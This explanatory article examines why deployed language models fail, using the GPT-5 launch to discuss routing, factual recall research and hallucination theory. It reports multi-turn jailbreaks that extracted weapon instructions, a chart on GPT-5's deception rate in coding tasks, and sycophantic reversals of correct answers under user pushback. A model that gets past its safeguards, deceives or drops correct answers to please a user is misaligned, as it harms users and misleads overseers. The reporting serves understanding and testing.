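# Why deployed language models fail: factual errors, model routing and jailbreaks

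## The GPT-5 launch and the parts of a deployed AI system

GPT-5 is a family of large language models that OpenAI, an American company, released on 7 August 2025 in its chatbot ChatGPT. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and a chatbot uses those predictions to reply to its users. Such models score very highly on hard examinations but still get well-known facts wrong. They can also answer the same question well one time and badly the next, partly because several models can run under one product name. And users can write prompts that get around a model's *safety training*, which teaches it to decline or limit harmful answers. These problems were already familiar, and all three appeared within days of the GPT-5 launch, in a product that had 700 million weekly users, according to VentureBeat.

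### The launch

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), described "one unified system" made up of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers) for harder ones, and a *router* that selects which model answers each request. Users would no longer have to pick a model from a menu of confusing names. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI billed the system as giving "the best answer, every time". At the press briefing, which IEEE Spectrum covered, OpenAI's Nick Turley said that GPT-5 "just knows when to think". The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-5 to a "PhD-level expert".

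On prompts typical of ordinary ChatGPT use, and with web search on, OpenAI found GPT-5's answers about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o, the previous default model. For the reasoning model, the reduction was about 80% compared with its predecessor, o3. These relative figures don't show how many errors remain. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical and safety document released on launch day, reports that the reasoning model without web access got 55% right and 40% wrong on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It gave no answer to the other 5% or so. Researchers call it a *hallucination* when a model presents a false statement as fact, and *abstention* when it declines to answer because it does not know. GPT-5 probably hallucinated less than earlier models, but it rarely abstained.

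The first embarrassment of launch day came from mistakes in OpenAI's charts. A bar chart in the livestream presented GPT-5's score of 52.8 as better than an older model's higher score, an error that Futurism's *Off the Charts* covers at some length. The news article *OpenAI gets caught vibe graphing* points to another slide, which gave GPT-5 a 50.0% rate of deception on coding tasks, while the system card gives 17%. Altman blamed human error by tired staff who had been working late. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* quotes him explaining that one slide had wrong bars and another had wrong numbers. OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post. The mistakes had no bearing on how good the model was, but they affected how the launch was received.

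Users began reporting errors after the launch. Healy (2025), a sociologist, asked GPT-5 on launch day how many times the letter b appears in *blueberry*. It answered three and kept to that answer when challenged. Another user asked for the US states with an R in their names and received a list that included Indiana, Illinois and Texas. Keegan (2025) collected this example and others in *GPT-5*. Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* records that a reporter at The Register asked for a map of the United States and got one with the right shapes but a state called "Onegon". VentureBeat described a failure on the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11. The next section explains how errors like these arise.

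On 8 August Altman posted a partial explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced. The "autoswitcher", his word for the part that routes requests between models, had broken the day before and was out of action for "a chunk of the day", so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He promised to change how the system chose between models, show people which model was answering, and let Plus subscribers keep using GPT-4o. The launch had removed GPT-4o and four other models from ChatGPT, which distressed some users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who credited GPT-4o with help through anxiety and depression. By that Sunday Altman had also promised paying users a much larger allowance of reasoning, and later in the month he told Platformer that "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout".

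### The first jailbreak claims

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards should block. Within a day of the release, three companies, NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX, said they had jailbroken GPT-5. All three sell security services, so a quick public success was good for business. Their claims shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but it does raise the question of how much testing they did. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, NeuralTrust and Tenable each reported a single success in getting instructions for making a weapon, NeuralTrust after three user messages and Tenable after four.

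SPLX ran a larger test, with more than 1,000 attack scenarios. GPT-5 scored 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety when no safety instructions accompanied the requests. With basic safety instructions, the scores rose to 43.4% and 57.1%. SPLX chose the attacks and scoring itself, which makes the absolute numbers hard to interpret. The increase between the two conditions is more informative because the attacker and scoring method stayed the same.

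OpenAI had examined the same question before the launch and got very different figures. Its staff applied known jailbreaks to requests that the model should not fulfil, then counted how often the output stayed within policy. OpenAI reported rates of 99.5% to 99.9% for the reasoning model, depending on the kind of request, and 93.4% to 97.8% for the fast model. The remaining attempts, which ended in a harmful answer, make up the *attack success rate*. This was at most about 0.5% for the reasoning model and 6.6% for the fast one, so safety also depended on which model handled a request.

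These results contradict the three firms less than the headlines suggested. Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, had also tested the reasoning model, and OpenAI included its findings in the system card. The team found strong resistance to generic jailbreaks in a single message but acknowledged that attacks tailored over several messages may occasionally succeed. NeuralTrust and Tenable both worked over several messages. The main disagreement is over how much effort such attacks take. Microsoft's testers thought they took a great deal. Four messages does not sound like much, although that count covers only the successful conversation and leaves out any failed attempts before it. OpenAI did not dispute the claims in the statement that SC Media printed; a spokesperson said that the company keeps improving its safeguards.

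### One request, step by step

Newer models have long since replaced GPT-5. The leading ones in late 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, all released in November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). The model is still only one part of the *deployed system* that answers a user, which also includes hidden instructions, tools, filters and any router. Anthropic, for example, sells the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 for general use and as Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, for organisations that pass its checks. Anyone assessing how easily "the model" gives dangerous help would need to specify which product they mean.

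The model is trained in two stages before anyone uses it. In the first, *pretraining*, a training program has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. The program adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers inside it, to give the fragment that actually came next a higher probability. Facts end up in the weights because they help with prediction; nobody enters them individually. A model's *parametric knowledge* is whatever it can state from its weights without looking anything up.

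*Post-training* further adjusts the same weights, using sample conversations, ratings of answers and problems with checkable solutions, until the text predictor behaves like an assistant. Reasoning models learn at this stage to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer. Safety training also happens at this stage. OpenAI had mostly trained its earlier models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. It trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer its safety policy allows, which can mean a general answer without the dangerous detail, and called this method safe completions. After post-training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

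These two stages contribute to both factual errors and jailbreaks. A model may never have stored a rare fact in its weights, or it may have stored the fact but fail to produce it when asked, which is a *recall failure*. Post-training can reward guessing when abstaining would be more honest. Safety training can leave gaps for requests that don't resemble its examples, and jailbreaks exploit those gaps.

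Suppose someone asks ChatGPT in August 2025 for the highest safe daily dose of a common painkiller. Before the question reaches the model, the software puts a *system prompt* in front of it, a set of instructions, hidden from the user, about how the model should behave. Companies that build their own products on GPT-5 can add further instructions. OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt priority over the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions priority over the user's. The models don't always follow this ranking, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5's fast model had become worse at following it.

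The software also splits the text into *tokens*, which may be whole words or pieces of words, and passes them to the model as numbers. The model receives these numbers instead of letters, so its input does not directly show the letters in *blueberry* when a user asks about them.

The router then chooses a model. The painkiller question is short and plain, so it would probably go to the fast model, or to a smaller "mini" version if the user had already reached a usage limit. This step causes much of the unevenness, because two people with the same question can get answers from different models. For the first two days, ChatGPT did not show users which model had answered. Zvi noted in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that OpenAI added a way to check on 9 August.

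A system may also use a *safety classifier*, a separate model that checks requests or answers, before or after the main model responds, and blocks or reroutes those it flags. OpenAI described always-on classifiers around GPT-5's reasoning model as a protection against biological misuse, and other systems use classifiers for other harms. A harmless question about doses can resemble a question about overdoses, and if a classifier flags it, the result is a *false positive*. The user may then get a refusal or a *fallback*, in which the system hands the request to a less capable model. The opposite error is a jailbreak, in which a disguised harmful request gets past both the classifier and the safety training.

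The model may next use *tools*, which are other programs it can run while it works. Web search is the important tool for facts. ChatGPT had it on by default, but many requests through OpenAI's interface for programmers ran without it. The answer about the painkiller depends on which pages the search returns and how faithfully the model reports them, or on parametric knowledge alone if the model doesn't have search.

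Finally, the model generates the answer one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software picks one, usually with some randomness (this is *sampling*), and the model predicts again from the longer text. Because of this randomness, the same model can give different answers to the same question. A wrong token early on also becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the rest of the answer. The blogger minimaxir (2025) asked ten models the blueberry question and published an answer in which GPT-5 first gives the count as three b's, then spells out the word and corrects the count to two.

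The same name can therefore cover different arrangements of parts. United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reports that, when given the equation 10.9 = x + 10.11, GPT-5 in Microsoft's office software produced different results in different modes.

### What launch-day anecdotes can show

A single screenshot, if genuine, proves that a failure exists. That is some evidence against a promise of the best answer every time, and Healy was right to be unimpressed by people who told him to phrase the question better. But a screenshot doesn't show how often the model fails. People post the funny answers and leave out the correct ones, so nobody knows how many correct ones there were. Healy himself added that one of his students had asked the same thing and got the right answer. Praise has the same weakness. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose review Zvi quotes, found GPT-5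 very accurate on the cuisine of northern Ghana, but that doesn't measure its overall accuracy any more than the blueberry example does.

Anecdotes are also weak evidence of which part of the system failed. Zvi complained that it was often unclear whether people were reacting to the fast model, the reasoning model or the router, and several of these changed within days of the release. The broken switch Altman described was easy to blame for everything that went wrong on the first day.

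For the blueberry, at least, minimaxir's test rules that explanation out. It ran 274 trials of the question, and GPT-5 Chat, the version in the test that corresponds to ChatGPT's fast model, did so badly that minimaxir checked the raw output for a fault in the test but found none. Requests sent straight to OpenAI's interface for that model gave the same poor results, and most of the other models answered correctly every time. This is much closer to a measurement of *reliability*, which means doing a task correctly every time, across repeats and small changes in conditions, but it covers only one question about one word. GPT-5 Chat answered the older and more famous question about the r's in *strawberry* correctly in all 100 of its trials, and minimaxir suspects that developers had put that question into their training data because people kept asking it. If so, a failure that has gone viral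 makes a poor test a year later, whether the model passes or fails.

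## How a model stores facts and why it gets familiar ones wrong

When a model without web search completes "The poet Dante was born in" with "Florence", it gets the answer from its weights. Researchers partly understand how this happens, and their findings help explain how a model can make errors about subjects that appear often in its training data.

### From a name to an answer

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention* adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, and the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) adds the result of processing that vector on its own. A vector x entering a layer therefore leaves as x + a + m, where a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, the model converts the final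 token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, retrieve a fact about a named subject. For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, each giving a subject and a relation (such as "is owned by"). They then blocked parts of the computation and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

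In the early layers, the model adds associations with the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. For "Iron Man", the words recovered from this vector included Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark. In later layers, close to half of the 50 top-scoring words were ones Wikipedia uses when discussing the subject. Most of these associations come from the early MLPs. Switching off ten layers of them in GPT-2 cut the share of related words by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

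Attention then carries the relation, "was born in", to the final position, where the model produces its answer. Blocking that path lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. In somewhat higher layers, attention connects the final position to the name and extracts the one association that fits the relation. Blocking this connection lowered the probability by up to 60%.

Before extraction, the right answer ranked on average only about 1,000th among the words that the subject's vector pointed to, so extraction has to select it from many candidates. Dante's vector presumably points to Ravenna, where he died, as well as to Florence, so an error in extraction would produce a wrong city that is still connected to Dante. This is an inference, because Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. They also saw attention extract the answer this way in only about 70% of cases.

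It isn't clear how much of this carries over to current models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but found that models built like Qwen, a Chinese model family, rely more on attention. Both types may well gather associations and then select one, but the exact location of a fact evidently varies between architectures.

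### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

A model also needs a way to decline to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They split its internal activity into *features*, patterns that each tend to become active for one recognisable concept, and traced which features strengthened or suppressed others.

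Researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model had no information about. Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him. The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed these features, and Haiku replied "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.

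The same thing can happen without any interference. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not help write. Some of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less familiar name and one of the researchers on the study, Haiku answered that it could not name a paper. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the model may recognise a name while having nothing else stored about the person, and that recognition alone can be enough to suppress "don't know".

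This would make an obscure paper by a famous person a riskier subject than one by an unknown person. Post-training affects how readily a model guesses in such a case, which the next section covers. The evidence for the circuit is good but narrow. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They had to push the features well beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the Jordan question. They cite a separate group that had found similar features for known and unknown names by another method, but this does not establish that the leading models of late 2026 contain the same circuit.

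### Rare facts and limited storage

A model can't extract an association it didn't learn in training. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how much this learning depends on repetition in the training data. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion *parameters* (weights), answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten such documents existed, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

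Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the researchers checked in two ways. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second version did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The document count was rough, since only about 60% of a checked sample contained even partly relevant information, but the retraining is strong evidence that repetition matters.

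Storage capacity also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated it by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people, which let them calculate exactly how much information there was to store. A value chosen at random from D possibilities carries log₂ D bits, so a birthplace chosen from 200 cities carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. After enough training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a birthplace needs roughly four parameters. The researchers estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

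So a lack of space probably isn't why a large model gets a famous birthplace wrong. But the 2-bit figure requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, it fell to 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a further factor of 20. Adding a marker to the useful text, much like putting a website's name at the start of each page, reduced that loss to a factor of two. Real training data is full of junk, and most obscure people are mentioned far fewer than 1,000 times.

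Both results have held up in part. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which changes the constant but leaves the limit in place. Li also tested many models on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 models of known size, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models did not measurably outperform older ones of the same size, although small models became much better at reasoning over the same period. A model can apply one reasoning method to thousands of problems, but it has to store the founding year of each obscure museum separately. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably give the field and one genuine work or affiliation of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

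Li wrote the paper alone and works at a company, Pine AI. The test marks each answer as right or wrong, so the score can't be used to tell a fact the model never stored from one it stored but failed to produce.

### Facts learned in one direction

People who learn that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can usually also name Pfeiffer's son, but *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often can't reverse a fact in this way. The researchers further trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, each phrased 30 ways. When the description came first in training, the largest model gave the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but gave the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first in training and the model was prompted with the description, it assigned the correct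 name no higher a probability than a random one.

Pretraining is a plausible cause. A sentence that names Cruise before his mother trains the model to predict her name from his, but not his from hers, and text about celebrities rarely starts with their parents. Berglund and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they took the pairs it got right and asked for the child instead, it succeeded in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

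Whether a model can recall a fact in reverse depends partly on how it was trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that more data alone doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare however much text a developer collects, and a rare fact may appear in only one order. They proposed training on the text backwards as well as forwards, while keeping the words within names in their original order.

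Current models still show the effect, but it is much weaker than in the 2023 results. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 without reasoning recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed it. With reasoning, the gap shrank from about 9 points to 2. Given a list of possible answers, models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. The section on unrecalled facts below describes the test in full.

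Calderon and colleagues take this last result to mean that the models have the link in both directions but struggle to recall it in one. They may be right, but another possible explanation is that a list of possible answers puts the missing name in the prompt, and the model can then check each name in the direction it learned. For example, it may be able to link the band Oasis to the club where they first played without having stored the link from the club to Oasis. Reasoning could also help by producing candidates for the model to check. The difference hardly matters to a user, because in either case the reversal curse no longer means that a model cannot answer a reversed question. Berglund and colleagues had already found that models reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt.

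### Facts that changed after training

A model's weights stay fixed after training, so its parametric knowledge stops at its *training cutoff*, the date at which its training text ends. If a minister resigns the following week, the model will keep naming that minister until someone replaces the model or gives it newer information. The model has stored and recalled the fact correctly, but the fact is out of date.

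Facts that changed shortly before the cutoff are probably a problem too. The web may have years of pages naming the old office-holder and only a few weeks of pages naming the new one. If repetition matters as much as Kandpal and colleagues found, the older answer has an advantage even though the newer one was in the training data. Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that change over time, so their results don't show how often this happens.

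A model from late 2026 has the same basic limitation as GPT-2. A larger model still lacks next week's news, and longer reasoning can't recover a fact that was never stored in the weights. The practical remedy is search, which also helps with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a search system supplied a relevant document, models' accuracy depended much less on how often a fact had appeared in training, though the search systems themselves did slightly better on well-covered facts.

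### Facts that are stored but don't come out

Calderon and colleagues, most of them at Google, built a test to find out why models get facts wrong, which ordinary factual tests don't show. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They excluded facts that a model could easily guess. They ran 13 models on the test, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and collected eight responses to every question.

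The researchers had no access to the weights, so they tested storage by giving the model the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact, typically about 100 words, and cutting it off just before the answer. With reasoning switched off, the model had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The researchers counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable responses were correct on either task. The idea is that a model should do best in a setting that resembles its training, so if it fails even there, the fact probably isn't in the weights.

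To count as known, a fact had to meet a stricter standard. The model had to answer four separate questions correctly more than half the time, without the passage. Two of them followed the order of the original text and two reversed it. Each fact then fell into one of several groups:

| Stored? | All four questions correct? | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, without reasoning | Direct recall |
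| Yes | Only with reasoning | A recall failure that reasoning repairs |
| Yes | No, even with reasoning | A lasting recall failure |
| No | No | A missing fact |
| No | Only with reasoning | An inference, a good guess or a fact the storage test missed |

The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, and with reasoning they still failed on 11% to 12%. For GPT-5.2, recall failures made up more than 70% of the remaining errors. A fact counted as failed if even one of its four results was bad, so these figures are not the share of questions the models got wrong.

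Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about a fifth of the facts they had not stored. The questions asked for single facts, such as where Oasis played their first show, and needed no chain of deductions. The most likely explanation is therefore that the intermediate text brings up related material, which makes the answer easier to reach. Responses also became more consistent with reasoning, which counts against another explanation the researchers considered, that reasoning produces more varied answers and so gives the model more chances to be right.

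Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. The gap in recall was larger. The model directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-visited. Kandpal and colleagues' basic finding that models are worse at rare facts still holds. However, they also extrapolated that models might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, which now looks too pessimistic for the kind of fact found in Wikipedia.

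This result is compatible with Li's finding that storage still limits what a model can answer, because the two studies tested different kinds of facts. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, and even its little-read pages are prominent compared with the publication record of a rarely cited computer scientist. Model size also mattered in Calderon and colleagues' own results. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of missing facts fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. A reasonable reading is that the best models have now stored most encyclopaedic facts but often fail to produce them, while more obscure facts are often missing altogether.

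These results call for some caution because a hundred words of context might allow an educated guess, despite the filtering, which would make storage look better than it is. Google's Gemini also both wrote and graded the questions, although a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with its grades 98.2% of the time. The exact percentages are also out of date for the leading models of late 2026, which are newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

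### Errors with other causes: letters, pictures and pushback

Several of the most widely shared GPT-5 mistakes had little to do with stored facts. The model miscounted letters in *blueberry* because it processes text as tokens rather than individual letters, and it got the list of US states containing an R wrong for the same reason. When Gizmodo asked for that list for *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine*, GPT-5 gave the correct total, 21, but included Illinois, Massachusetts and Minnesota, which have no R. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash also failed, counting 24 and 34 states respectively.

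Tokens make these questions difficult but not impossible. Most of the other models in minimaxir's test also work with tokens and still counted correctly. A model can learn how its tokens are spelled, and it can write a word out letter by letter before counting, as GPT-5 did correctly for Alaska in the Gizmodo conversation. Models tend to make the mistake when they give the count before spelling out the word.

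The Register's map with "Onegon" on it, where every state name except Montana and Kansas was wrong, has a different explanation. Language Log repeated the request and got a somewhat better map that still had "Morota" in place of North Dakota. But when the blog's author asked the same model for a written list of the states with their capitals and areas, it made no mistakes. The model could therefore recall the state names from its weights. The errors arose when the system drew the image, probably because it was drawing shapes that look like writing, as one commenter suggested.

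The invented presidents, such as "Willian H. Brusen", also came from a drawing request, this time for a timeline. Language Log did not report a written list of presidents for comparison, so the diagnosis is a little less certain. But after one of the drawings, GPT-5 wrote that the timeline contained incorrect and fictional names, and none of its next seven attempts got every name right. A gap in its knowledge of American history would not explain why it could identify the problem in text but kept repeating it in drawings.

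A model may also drop a correct answer when a user objects, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. Gizmodo's reporter asked GPT-5 why it had put Vermont on the list of states with an R, and it correctly defended the answer. When he told it that Vermont has no R, it agreed. It also agreed the first time he made the same false claim about Oregon. He could not get it to agree that Alaska has an R, but during that exchange it wrongly added that Washington and Wisconsin do.

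Healy had the opposite experience with *blueberry*, where GPT-5 stuck to a wrong answer. Whether a model backs down is therefore a poor guide to whether its first answer was right, because asking "are you sure?" also tests how the model handles disagreement.

### One question and its possible causes

Suppose a model gets a familiar fact wrong and says that the capital of Kazakhstan is Nur-Sultan. The correct answer is Astana. Kazakhstan renamed the city Nur-Sultan in 2019 and restored the old name in 2022.

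A missing fact is the least likely cause, because the capital of a country appears in an enormous number of documents. If the model's training text ended before the 2022 change, the answer is out of date. If the text ended later, the weights probably contain both names, and the model has produced the wrong one. The country's familiarity would not prompt the model to answer "I don't know". The direction of the question could also matter. A model that gets this one wrong might still correctly name the country whose capital is Astana.

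The error might also come from the circumstances in which the model answered. The model may have written Astana at first and changed it when the user insisted on Nur-Sultan. A garbled name on a generated map would suggest a fault in the image system, and a wrong count of the a's in *Astana* would suggest a problem with how the model's text is split into tokens.

To tell these apart, a tester should keep the model fixed, so that a router can't switch it, and turn off search and reasoning. The tester should first ask the plain question in text, perhaps eight times as Calderon and colleagues did, starting a new conversation each time. If the model answers Astana nearly every time, the fact is stored and easy to recall. The tester can then restore the original circumstances one by one, first the picture and then the objection, until the error returns. If it never does, the original wrong answer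 may have been an unlucky sample.

If the model mostly fails the plain question, the next step is to supply a passage from an up-to-date encyclopaedia article that stops just before the name of the capital. A correct completion suggests that the model has stored the fact but has trouble recalling it. Turning reasoning on should then help in many cases, and asking the question in reverse will show whether the failure depends on the question's direction. If the passage doesn't help, the current name is probably missing from the weights or overridden by an older one. Answering Nur-Sultan, which was correct in 2021, would suggest an older name is interfering, whereas Tashkent, the capital of neighbouring Uzbekistan, was never correct.

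The last step is to put a sentence with the correct answer into the prompt. Nearly any model should then answer correctly. If the model still outputs Nur-Sultan, neither a missing fact nor a recall failure can explain the error, and the tester should look at how the model uses the prompt.

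## Why a model guesses instead of saying it does not know

A model that lacks a fact, or fails to recall it, often gives a plausible answer instead of saying it does not know, even when the user has asked it not to guess. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

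Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes some false statements statistically hard to avoid, and that post-training fails to remove them because most tests of language models reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds an experiment.

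### From sorting statements to generating them

During pretraining, a model learns only how probable each piece of text is, from text that has no labels marking it true or false. Kalai and colleagues prove that generating valid statements is, in a precise sense, harder than sorting valid statements from false ones, so a model that would sort them badly must also generate errors.

The theorem divides a finite set of plausible statements into V, the valid ones, and E, the errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. Each statement x has probability p(x) in the training text, which the theorem assumes contains no errors, and the model gives it probability p̂(x). The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

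The sorting task mixes two kinds of statement in equal parts: statements from the training text, and errors picked at random from E. To use the model as a sorter, mark a statement as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. Let err_iiv be the share of statements that this rule sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

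The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is tiny for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that the rule marks as valid and the share of the training text that it marks as valid. If the rule sorts 25% of birthday statements wrongly and δ is close to zero, at least 49% of the model's birthday statements will be false.

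The proof starts by writing twice the sorting error as the share of training text that the rule rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so its probability of generating an accepted error is at least the share of errors that the rule accepts. The rejected share of the training text is at most δ larger than the rejected share of the model's output. This rejected output consists of the remaining errors and some valid statements. Each of these valid statements has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. The probabilities of the accepted and rejected errors add up to err, and rearranging gives the inequality.

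A small δ requires only a weak form of *calibration*. In the usual sense, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall could improve its predictions just by rescaling those probabilities. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning.

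The inequality also covers errors that missing facts don't cause. A model that predicts each word from only the two before it cannot use the pronoun at the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of". It will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues attribute both this kind of error and miscounted letters to poor models.

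### Facts that appear only once

A second theorem uses the training text to estimate the error rate on facts without any pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the text contains ten statements of people's birthdays: five for Einstein, three for Marie Curie and one each for two obscure people. Two of the ten statements give a birthday that appears only once, so the *singleton rate* is 20%.

Alan Turing found that this rate estimates how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the statements are singletons, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people who are not in the training text. A calibrated model gives dates for such people about as often as real text does, but it can only pick the dates at random, so it should be wrong about 20% of the time. These errors concern the missing people, and the people mentioned once are used only to estimate how common such cases are.

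Ten statements are far too few for the theorem itself, which holds with a probability of at least 99% and includes a correction for sample size:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. If the singleton rate is 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate before subtracting δ is about 18% with 100 million examples and under 8% with one million.

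Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely hallucinate about the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the training text. The singleton bound therefore explains little about errors on familiar facts. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that these errors more often begin with a failure to recall the fact. The model then still has to guess or abstain, and the second half of the argument applies to that choice.

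### What the theorem assumes

Some of the assumptions make the result stronger. For example, it assumes that the training text has no mistakes. Real text does, so a real model should make more errors than one trained on perfect text. Other assumptions limit where the result applies. The singleton theorem treats each answer as random, but a person's name often suggests a country or a generation, so a guess about a birthplace will do better than chance. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them.

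The meaning of "valid" matters too. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which the singleton bound builds, defines a fact as whatever the source documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out. In the 2025 version, errors can be defined as actual falsehoods, and the inequality still holds.

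The assumption that δ is small has the largest practical consequences. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it does not contradict the theorem. Its only output is a sentence that makes up very little of the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound drops to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues give the more useful example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

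The theorem limits pretrained models, but developers can change a model's behaviour after pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses this point to reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The *Nature* version adds that a well-behaved model should be "poorly calibrated", but only as measured by δ. A model that abstains whenever it is less than 90% sure no longer matches the training text, but its confidence can still match how often it is right.

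### Why guessing gets the better score

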